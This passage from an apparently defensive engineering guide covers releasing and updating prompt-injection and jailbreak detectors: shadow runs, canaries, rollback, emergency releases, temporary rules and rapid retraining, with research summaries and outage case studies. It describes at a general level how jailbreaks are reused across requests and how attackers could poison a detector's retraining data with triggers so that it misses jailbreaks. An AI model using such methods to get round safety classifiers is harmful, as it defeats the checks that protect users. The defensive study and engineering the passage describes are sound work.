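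Uber's own benchmark results show why the separation matters. Accuracy rose from 93.2% to 95.9% after the researchers studied the system's mistakes on the benchmark and reworded the list of allowed requests. Both figures come from the same benchmark, so some of the gain could come from fitting those examples, although the researchers also report a separate held-out check. In production, Uber reports that the system wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate interactions and wrongly allows fewer than 2% of those it should block. Uber doesn't compare this with a simpler approval process, so it is unclear how much the separation contributes.

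An operator that buys its detector can still apply the same rules to the parts it controls. For example, if it writes an exclusion rule after reading a set of mistakes, it should test the rule on prompts outside that set. Someone other than the person who wants the update should approve it.

### The shadow run and the review

In a shadow run, both versions receive the same live requests, but the application acts only on the old version's decisions. A week is a sensible minimum because it includes both working days and a weekend. Similarly, new and updated rules in Cloudflare's web firewall log matching requests without blocking them for the first week, according to the company's *WAF changelog overview*.

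A shadow run can find faults that offline tests miss, because the text comes through the production code. For example, the application may cut documents differently than the test program does, or the new version may be too slow at the busiest hour.

It also produces a long list of changed decisions, which *Persona Guardrail* treats as cases to investigate rather than errors. With the earlier figures for 100,000 legitimate prompts, the invented service would newly block 4,995 legitimate requests a day and release 5,994. Reading them all would take 183 hours at a minute each. Reviewers can instead read a random sample, plus examples from each large customer and each repeated template.

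Newly missed attacks are harder to find. Suppose, as in the earlier attack-test example, that the old version catches 588 old attacks and 368 recent ones a day, while the new version catches 570 and 392. The new version therefore misses at least 18 attacks a day that the old one catches, and these are mixed in with the 5,994 legitimate requests it releases. A reviewer who read 1,000 of these requests at random would find about three attacks.

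The model never answered these requests because the old version blocked them, so reviewers have no harmful replies to help narrow the search. The operator can run the requests through an isolated copy of the application with no real data or working tools. Reviewers can then start with those that produce harmful replies or unexpected tool calls.

### Fixing the threshold before the canary

If the detector returns scores, the operator next uses stored legitimate prompts to reset the threshold. The operator can apply the new threshold to the scores already logged in the shadow run instead of repeating the run, but needs to repeat the attack test and review any decisions that the new threshold changes.

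The operator should then save the detector version, threshold, text preparation and any extra rules as one fixed package. Uber uses the same package for the shadow run, limited enforcement and full release, and makes any later edits in a new one. Otherwise, an engineer could fix a small problem during limited enforcement and release a combination that nobody had tested.

### What a canary can and can't show

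During a canary, the new version makes real decisions for a small share of traffic. At 1% of the invented service's traffic, it handles 10,000 requests a day, of which 9,990 are legitimate and 10 are attacks.

The canary reveals false alarms quickly. If the new version has the expected false-positive rate of 0.9%, the canary will produce about 90 false alarms a day, and chance alone would push the count above 120 on only about one day in a thousand. If the true rate were 1.9%, the count would pass 120 after about 15 hours, and the canary would have wrongly blocked roughly 64 more requests than expected. The same fault in a full release would wrongly block almost 10,000 more requests a day. Reviewers have to read the flags to separate false alarms from attacks, but they can read 100 in less than two hours.

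Missed attacks take much longer to show up. If the new version missed 5% of attacks instead of 2%, the canary would let through one attack every two days instead of one every five. Distinguishing those rates reliably takes about 200 attacks, even if someone can identify every one:

| Share of traffic (illustration) | Legitimate requests a day | False alarms a day at 1% | Attacks a day | Days to receive 200 attacks |
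|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| 10% | 99,900 | 999 | 100 | 2 |
| 50% | 499,500 | 4,995 | 500 | 0.4 |

The operator could keep the old version running in the background on the canary's traffic and look for attacks that only the old version flags. In the example, there are 18 or more such attacks a day. The full shadow run receives all of them, but a 1% canary would receive only about one every five or six days, so finding none in the canary is weak evidence that the new version detects attacks as well as the old one.

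The canary's main advantage over a shadow run is that users experience the new blocks. A customer's software may treat a refusal as a network error and keep resending the same request. People may rephrase a blocked prompt and carry on, or contact support.

The operator should assign whole accounts to the canary rather than random requests, because otherwise the same prompt from the same person could pass one minute and fail the next. The canary should also include accounts from each important group. A random 1% of accounts would probably leave out a security company that sends 5% of the service's requests, so the operator could ask for a few volunteers at that company.

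After a canary release shows no problems, the operator can move the new version to 10% of traffic, then 50%, then all of it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2024), in guidance written with the FBI and an Australian agency, recommends written limits for acceptable error rates and says that teams may need an automatic emergency stop. The automatic stop is especially useful at night, when reviewers aren't available to read flags. It can trigger on the total number of flags, and a person can decide in the morning whether they were false alarms or a surge in attacks.

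### Running two versions together

An operator can also enforce both versions for a while, blocking a request if either version flags it or only if both do. On the 100,000 legitimate prompts, both versions flagged 400, only the old one flagged 600, and only the new one flagged 500. Blocking when either version flags a prompt therefore gives 1,500 false blocks, and blocking only when both do gives 400.

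The table adds the attack figures from the shadow-run example. It gives a range for the combined rules because the number of attacks they catch depends on how many attacks both versions miss.

| Rule (illustration) | False blocks per 100,000 | False blocks a day | Attacks caught a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version alone | 1,000 | 9,990 | 956 |
| New version alone | 900 | 8,991 | 962 |
| Block if either flags | 1,500 | 14,985 | 980 to 1,000 |
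| Block only if both flag | 400 | 3,996 | 918 to 938 |

Blocking when either version flags is a sensible temporary measure if missed attacks are very costly and each version catches attacks that the other misses. Compared with the new version alone, it stops 18 to 38 more attacks and wrongly blocks 5,994 more requests a day. At $0.50 per false block, the extra blocks cost about $3,000 a day. To justify that, a miss has to cost at least $79 if the rule stops 38 more attacks a day, or $167 if it stops 18. The rule would suit the earlier example of an agent without other safeguards, where a miss costs $410, but not the chatbot, where a miss costs $1, or the agent with approvals, where it costs $41.

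Blocking a request only when both versions flag it is a sensible interim step when false blocks are the main concern. It never blocks a request that the old version would have passed, so customers have time to change their prompts before the new version takes over. Compared with the new version alone, it avoids 4,995 false blocks a day, worth about $2,500, but misses 24 to 44 more attacks. It is therefore worth using if a miss costs less than about $57, but is unsuitable for an agent that could leak private files.

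Uber measured a similar trade-off when it added a list of blocked requests to its list of allowed ones. The share of attacks detected rose from 97.0% to 99.2%, but the share of legitimate messages wrongly blocked rose from 3.6% to 8.2%. One model applied both lists, so this wasn't a test of two detector versions, but it shows that adding a second reason to block can more than double false alarms for a small gain in detection.

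A third option is to block requests that both versions flag and send requests that only one version flags to a reviewer. On the invented service, this would send reviewers about 11,000 legitimate requests a day. An internal tool with 1,000 requests a day would send 11, which one person could check in a few minutes.

Running two versions takes more computing time, and each request has to wait for the slower one. The operator should stop running both by a set date, before the provider retires the old version. If the operator wants to keep a combined rule permanently, it should first check whether a different threshold on the new version alone would give a similar result.

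### Keeping a way back

After full enforcement starts, the operator should keep the old version ready for at least a month, so that monthly jobs run while the change can still be reversed. To reverse it, the operator has to restore the old threshold, text preparation and rules along with the old detector. CISA's guidance also calls for checking that a rollback has worked and practicing regularly with simulated incidents. For a detector, the simplest check is to read the version number in new log entries.

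On Model Armor, customers can change the version number in an existing template. But they can't create new templates with a Legacy version, and Google Cloud doesn't say whether they can switch an existing template back to a Legacy version. It is safer to keep two templates, one pinned to each version, and have the application switch between them.

An operator can return to the old version only until that version retires. One that moves from v2 to v3 on 5 December 2026 has 12 days to switch back. After that, Google's fallback for v2 in most regions is v3, the version the operator would be trying to leave.

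Reversing the update means losing the new version's improvements. If the problem affects only one customer, the operator can return just that customer to the old version and keep the new one for everyone else. A reversal changes only future decisions, so if the application suspended accounts because of false alarms, someone has to find those accounts in the log and restore them.

### The CrowdStrike outage

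These stages protect an operator only if every change goes through them. On 19 July 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor, security software that runs on customers' computers, crashed Windows machines around the world. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's estimate that about 8.5 million devices were affected and reports major disruption at hospitals and airlines.

Many organisations hold back new software to avoid this kind of failure. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that customers could run the latest sensor version or stay one or two versions behind. But this setting didn't control some detection rules, called Rapid Response Content, which CrowdStrike sent separately and faster. The faulty rules went to Windows machines with sensor version 7.11 or later. Version 7.11 had been available since February, so a customer that had deliberately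 held back a newer version could still receive the faulty rules.

The rules had passed CrowdStrike's checks. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the new type of rule could refer to 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. In the tests and the first four releases, the rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never had to read it. One of the July rules required a particular value, and the sensor crashed when it tried to read the missing input. The program that checked the rules also expected 21 inputs. CrowdStrike lists the earlier successful releases among its reasons for trusting the July update.

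CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told a House hearing that the company released 10 to 12 such updates a day and had sent them "to all customers in one session" (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Committee Examines CrowdStrike Processes in First Congressional Hearing*, 2024). CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes, but that didn't repair machines that had already crashed. In *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024), he says that repairs were manual at first and that about 99% of Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the outage.

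CrowdStrike now releases this content in stages. It starts with a canary, then moves through increasingly large groups, and waits after each stage to collect data. The root cause analysis lists crashes, slow performance and sudden increases in false positives among the problems that staging should contain.

Customers also gained more control. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes separate schedules for test systems, workstations and critical infrastructure, and the option to pin content to a particular version. The settings in CrowdStrike's *content_update_policy* let a customer take content early, at general release, or up to 72 hours later. Customers can also pause most kinds of content, but not what CrowdStrike classes as system-critical.

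The outage came from a software crash, and CrowdStrike distinguishes Rapid Response Content from its AI models, so the outage can't be used to estimate how often a new classifier version will block too much or miss attacks. It does show that a pin controls only the updates that come through one route. A detector's operator should therefore also test and stage any changes it makes outside the pinned version, such as new phrase lists and exclusion rules.

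### An emergency route

Sometimes a week-long shadow run would do more harm than a faulty release. CISA advises suppliers to consider a different speed for urgent security fixes, and warns that customers who stay on older versions can take on unmanaged risks. An operator can define an emergency route in advance and use it only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Someone has confirmed that a current attack works against the application and that the pinned version misses it.
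2. The new version catches the attack at the threshold the operator will use.
3. The expected harm from waiting is greater than the expected cost of a bad release.
4. The on-call engineer has practised the reversal and can complete it within minutes.
5. Someone other than the proposer approves the release, and the approval expires after seven days unless the new version has passed the remaining checks.

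The third condition keeps operators from treating every new attack as an emergency. Suppose the old version misses 43 attacks of a new kind each day, and the new version would catch them all. Waiting a week costs about $15,000 at $50 per miss, or $301 at $1 per miss. Beattie and colleagues found that software patches had an 18% chance of being bad. If the same is true of the new version, and a bad release costs $5,000 before the operator reverses it a day later, the expected cost of the emergency route is $900, so it makes sense at $50 per miss but not at $1. The operator should assume a higher chance of failure if the supplier rushed the release.

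The emergency route keeps the offline tests on stored prompts and a short canary, but skips the week-long shadow run and postpones most of the review. A canary on 10% of the invented service's traffic receives about 4,160 legitimate requests in an hour. At a 1% false-positive rate, it would produce about 42 false alarms, and if that rate doubled, the rise to 83 would be obvious. On 1% of traffic, the same doubling would be a rise from about four to eight, which could easily be chance. After the release, the operator runs the old version in the background and completes the postponed review.

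A Cloudflare outage on 5 December 2025 shows why even an urgent change needs a canary. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers were protecting customers against a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. They introduced the main change gradually, but an internal testing tool didn't support it, so they turned the tool off through a system that sends changes to every server within seconds. That second change triggered an old bug. Nearly all requests to the affected websites, which accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic, failed for about 25 minutes.

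Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident three minutes after the change, so even a ten-minute canary would probably have caught the fault before it reached most customers. The engineers had followed an established procedure for disabling rules, but Cloudflare had never used it on that type of rule. An operator should practise using its emergency switch on the detector and settings it actually runs. Cloudflare has since revised its emergency procedures and completed work on safer configuration changes.

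The operator also has to decide what the application will do if the new detector fails to load or stops responding. Cloudflare planned to have its systems return to a known-good state or let traffic through without scoring it. A few minutes without screening might be acceptable for a public chatbot. An agent that can send private files should switch to the old detector, or stop taking risky actions until a detector is working again.

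## Responding to a new attack before the next release

The emergency route works only once the provider releases a version that catches the attack, which may take weeks. Until then, an operator can keep its pinned detector and add a temporary rule, a small extra classifier, tighter permissions for an agent, or a detector that it retrains itself. The pinned detector's own decisions stay reproducible, and the operator can later remove the addition without changing the pin.

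If the application blocks whatever either the pinned detector or an extra layer flags, adding the layer can't cause new misses, but it can add false blocks. Suppose the pinned detector misses 43 attacks of a new kind each day at the invented service, and the extra layer catches 90% of them, or about 39. If the layer also flags 0.1% of the legitimate requests that the pinned detector passes, it wrongly blocks about 990 more requests a day. At $0.50 per false block, the layer is worth having if a miss costs more than about $13.

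| Layer | Speed | Reach | False-positive risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-text rule | Minutes | Copies of one text | Low, unless the text is a common phrase |
| Pattern rule | Minutes to hours | Close variants | Higher, because people quote and discuss attacks |
| Small extra classifier | Hours to a day | Texts with a similar meaning | Depends on the harmless examples |
| Tighter agent permissions | Minutes to hours | Any attack that needs the restricted tool | No false flags, but legitimate tasks wait or fail |
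| Retraining | 16 to 24 hours at Sangfor, weeks elsewhere | Many variants of the attack | Depends on the harmless examples |

The times for rules and permissions are rough estimates for an operator that has already practised the change.

### Rules, extra classifiers and permissions

According to Microsoft, blocklists on Azure match only exact text, so an attacker can get past one by changing a word. They are still useful when many people paste the same prompt. A pattern rule covers more variants, but it may also block a support ticket that quotes the attack or a security analyst's question about it. The operator should test any new rule on stored legitimate prompts before enforcing it.

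Azure customers can also create their own categories of content to block. The "rapid" version needs only a definition and a few examples. It looks for text with a similar meaning and uses a lightweight classifier. The "standard" version trains a separate model, which can take several hours. Microsoft asks for at least 50 examples and says deployment can take up to 24 hours.

The standard version handles five requests a second, but the invented service averages almost 12, so it would have to send only its riskiest traffic, such as documents from outside the company. The version returns only a yes or no, so the operator has no threshold to adjust. Microsoft describes these categories as a way to handle harmful content, so an operator should check that a category trained on a jailbreak still recognises the technique when the harmful request changes.

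Tighter permissions can reduce the harm from an attack even if no detector recognises it. The operator of an email agent can turn off sending, or require approval for each message, while training a classifier. In the earlier example, 43 missed injections a day cost about $17,600 with no other safeguards and about $1,760 with approvals in place. But restricting tools doesn't prevent harmful text in a chatbot's replies, and it delays people who rely on the agent.

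The right layer depends partly on how urgent the attack is. Anthropic has drafted a scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the last. The score depends on four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how much effort it takes to use
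- how easily an attacker can find it

Anthropic designed the scale for its own kind of model, but other operators can ask the same questions. A public prompt that makes an agent send private files justifies restricting the agent within the hour. The fix for a jailbreak that takes many attempts and only makes a chatbot swear can usually wait for the next release.

### Learning from one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) argued that developers should learn to block new jailbreaks quickly instead of relying on a detector that resists every attack. They tested the idea on six jailbreak strategies and three language models, each guarded by the detector Llama Guard 2.

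The defenders started with one successful example of each strategy. A language model then tried up to 1,000 times per strategy to write similar prompts with different harmful requests. The strongest of five defences fine-tuned the detector on these variants and on ordinary user prompts. It cut the success rate of the original strategies more than 240-fold, and that of altered versions it hadn't seen more than 15-fold.

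The generated variants accounted for much of the improvement. About 12% of attacks succeeded when the researchers fine-tuned the detector on the original examples alone, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of variants.

Peng and colleagues also had a language model write pattern rules. Rules written from one example per strategy cut the success rate of those strategies more than 15-fold, but they did much worse than the fine-tuned detector on altered versions. A rule can therefore stop the current form of an attack while the operator trains a detector that catches more variants.

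All five defences refused more harmless prompts than the original system, though the fine-tuned detector added very few refusals. It may add more on an operator's own traffic, because the harmless prompts for training and testing both came from WildChat, and the researchers acknowledge that the detector partly adapted to that dataset.

The approach also depends on someone noticing an attack before it does much damage. Peng and colleagues warn that the approach may not be enough on its own if a single reply can cause substantial harm.

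A quick response can also increase false positives. Anthropic says the classifier it trained in June 2026 to block the reported bypass of Claude Fable 5 flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Earlier that month, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers to respond to new threats.

Reducing a broad filter's false alarms can take longer than adding the filter. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. Anthropic says it then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, consulting experts, preparing new training data and retraining. An operator that adds a broad filter in an emergency should plan time to narrow it.

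### Retraining on the detector's own labels

An operator that can train a detector can retrain it on a schedule instead of waiting for a particular attack. People would normally have to label the new prompts, but Piet and colleagues tested whether the detector could label them itself.

The researchers trained the first version of the detector on human-labelled data. Each week, the current version labelled that week's prompts as attacks or harmless, and the researchers added all of them to the training data. They then trained a new version on everything collected so far and used it the following week. For comparison, they also froze one detector and retrained another each week on the correct labels.

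| First training period | False-positive rate | Frozen detector | Retrained on its own labels | Retrained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.1% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| One month | 1% | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week | 0.3% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One week | 1% | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |

The percentages are detection rates. Retraining the detector on its own labels worked as well as retraining it on human labels, given a month of human-labelled data to start from. In the last month of the study, retraining monthly worked as well as retraining weekly.

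When the detector started with only one week of data, retraining it on its own labels improved detection at a 0.3% false-positive rate but lowered it by half a point at 1%. That drop could be chance, because the researchers ran the experiment only once. The detector couldn't reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Retraining less often worked less well. With monthly retraining, detection at the 0.3% setting was 95.6%, almost the same as for the frozen detector.

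Smaller detectors also gained little from their own labels. At a 1% false-positive rate, a detector about a third the size of the larger model improved its detection rate from 93.5% to 94.6%, compared with 99.7% when it learned from human labels. When the researchers trained only a final classification layer on the larger model, detection fell from 96.4% to 95.6%. An operator with a small detector should therefore expect to pay for some human labelling.

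Having people label only the uncertain prompts would take less work than labelling all of them, but Piet and colleagues didn't test this. They used the detector's own labels instead. Retraining on the least certain half of each week's data gave 97.8% detection at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 99.8% for all of it.

Self-labelling works only if the detector already detects most new attacks. If it misses a completely new kind of attack, it labels those prompts harmless and then learns to keep allowing them. This helps explain why the retrained detector caught so few of the automated attacks absent from its data.

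Each retrained detector is also a new version, and it will classify some inputs differently from the previous one. An operator that wants stable decisions can run the retrained detector as an extra layer alongside the existing one, but must still run its release checks on every version.

### Finding attacks by their effect

To find attacks that the detector doesn't recognise, Piet and colleagues developed active monitoring, which tests what a prompt does to a model:

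1. The protected model answers the prompt, and a moderation tool checks the reply. The process continues only if the reply is harmful.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the text around it, which may be a reusable jailbreak.
3. The monitor combines that text with ten other harmful requests, each for a different type of harm, and sends the results to a small test model.
4. If the replies contain at least five types of harm, the monitor flags the original prompt as a jailbreak.

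The last step distinguishes a reusable jailbreak from a prompt that works for only one request. A one-off prompt tends to produce the same type of harm, or none, no matter which request the monitor inserts.

At a 1% false-positive rate, active monitoring found 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful replies and 81.5% of all attempts, including those that failed. Its performance stayed constant over the ten months. In the two unfamiliar families of automated attack, it found 79% and 51% of the prompts that produced harmful replies, compared with 14% and 10% for the retrained detector.

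Active monitoring can't block the first successful use of an attack, because it starts after the model has replied. It also misses injections that produce no harmful text. False positives came mainly from harmful requests that the model answered without any jailbreak, and from harmless text with words such as "wound" or "abuse".

It works better as a source of leads for analysts than as an automatic labeller. When the researchers used it to recheck everything the retrained detector had passed, detection rose from 99.8% to 99.9%, but the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 1.1%. On the invented service, that change would catch one more attack a day and add 999 false alarms. Analysts can instead group the flagged prompts by their shared text, confirm any new technique and add examples of it to the training data.

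### Sangfor's production system

Sangfor has automated most of the work between confirming a new threat and producing a retrained detector. Ming and colleagues describe five steps:

1. **Trigger (about 2 hours of human work).** Sangfor's security team learns of new threats from customers, red-team exercises, research papers and forums. Software also looks for clusters of at least 30 conversations that differ from the training data. A person confirms the threat, describes it and supplies at least 30 examples.
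2. **Generation (about 5 hours).** Language models write about 4,000 examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new jailbreak technique, they apply the same style to both kinds of request, so that the detector doesn't learn to block the style itself. For a new harmful subject, they write harmless requests on the same subject.
3. **Validation (about 3 hours).** The system checks each example's format and label, and whether the batch covers the threat properly. It then runs the current detector on each example eight times. It keeps every example that the detector gets wrong or is unsure about, plus some of the easier ones.
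4. **Retraining (about 6 hours).** Sangfor trains a fresh detector from the original base model on the new examples and all the data it has kept from earlier rounds.
5. **Deployment checks.** If the detector meets Sangfor's limits for the new threat and for earlier ones, it can go into production. A near miss leads to about 8 hours of corrective training, and a larger one sends the system back to generation. After a second failure, people take over.

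The process took 16 hours for most threats and 24 when it needed corrective training, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. These times don't appear to include Sangfor's release review. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that wrote the examples were weak in that language.

Later updates did little damage to detection of the threats that Sangfor had already added. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for the six threats that the researchers describe in detail:

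| Threat | March version | Version that added the threat | Last version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False territorial claims | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Requests in mathematical notation | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

General screening scores also rose on five of six public benchmarks between the March version and the last one, and fell by 0.2 points on the sixth. But the score on the sixth had dropped from 77.0 to 73.8 by the fourth update before recovering, so a customer that took every update could have had worse results for a while.

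Ming and colleagues report false positives separately for two threats. The rate fell from 17.8% to 1.5% on harmless prompts related to gambling, and from 66.9% to 1.7% on harmless role-play. These prompts resemble the new threats, so the figures can't be used to estimate false positives on ordinary traffic.

Those rates depended heavily on the choice of training examples. When the researchers kept only the examples that were difficult for the old detector, the gambling false-positive rate was 8.8% instead of 1.5%, and detection was also lower. An operator that retrains only on recent mistakes could therefore replace one set of errors with another.

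Two of the eight authors work at Sangfor, and the lead author did the research during an internship there. They chose the six threats and drew the main tests from Sangfor's traffic. The last detector scored between 92 and 97 on three sets based on published attacks, but those scores don't measure false alarms because the sets contain no harmless prompts.

An operator can use the same process without replacing its pinned detector. For example, it could train a small classifier on examples of the new attack and similar harmless prompts, then run that classifier beside the pinned version until the provider releases an update that detects the attack.

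### Contaminated training data

A detector retrained on new attacks learns partly from text that attackers wrote. *Rapid Poison* (2026) found that contaminating 1% of the retraining data could make a detector flag up to 100% of harmless prompts with a chosen feature, or miss up to 96% of jailbreaks with a chosen trigger. The simulated attackers could change only the jailbreak examples, not the harmless ones or any labels, so checking the labels isn't enough.

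Ordinary tests may not reveal the problem, because the detector can behave normally on prompts without the feature or trigger. The operator therefore needs to control what enters the training data:

- A person should confirm each new attack before the system generates examples from it. Ming and colleagues keep this step partly because it makes the process harder to contaminate.
- The operator should limit how many examples come from any one account or source.
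- The language model that writes variants should treat attack examples as untrusted text and have no access to tools or to the rest of the training data.
- Reviewers should read a sample of the generated examples. If 1% of a batch is contaminated, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one such example, though the reviewer still has to recognise it.
- Private tests should cover many topics, formats and customers, because a rise in false positives may affect only one group.

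The operator should also keep each training set so that it can undo a bad round of retraining. Sangfor retrains from the original base model each time, so a faulty detector's weights don't carry over to the next version. But Sangfor's training data accumulates, so it would also have to remove the contaminated examples before retraining.

Self-labelling needs the same precautions. Piet and colleagues found that errors didn't build up in their main experiment, but they assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector, so their results don't show that the method can withstand deliberate contamination. The stored prompts used to set a threshold also need protection from contamination.

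If the pinned detector stays in place, it will catch the attacks it caught before, even if the extra layer learns to ignore them. A contaminated layer can still block legitimate users, so the operator needs a quick way to turn it off.

### When a temporary rule should expire

A temporary rule can stay in place for years if nobody has to review it, as GitHub found with its old abuse rules. Each one should have an owner, a reason, a set of attacks it must catch and an expiry date.

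Seven days is a reasonable first time limit for a rule that skipped some of the usual checks. If the rule later passes those checks, the operator can extend it until the next version of the base detector is ready to test. The operator should schedule the review around the actual release, not the announced date, because providers' dates can change, as Google Cloud's did for Model Armor v3.

At the review, the operator should count only the attacks that would get through without the rule. Suppose that each day a rule stops 39 attacks that the pinned detector misses, but also wrongly blocks 200 requests, at a total cost of $100. At $50 per miss, the rule prevents $1,950 of expected harm a day. If a new base version catches all but one of those attacks, the rule prevents only $50 of expected harm a day and still costs $100, so the operator should remove it.

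A lack of recent matches is weaker evidence that the rule can be removed, since attackers may have stopped because of the rule and could return once it is gone. Before removing it, the operator should check that the base detector catches the saved attacks at its current threshold. The operator can then set the rule to log matches for a week without blocking them. If nothing important gets past the base detector, the operator can delete the rule and keep its examples in the attack test for future versions.

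Exclusion rules need shorter time limits because attackers can exploit them. Tighter permissions don't necessarily need to expire. If staff can work comfortably with an approval step, keeping it will also limit the damage from the next attack the detector misses.
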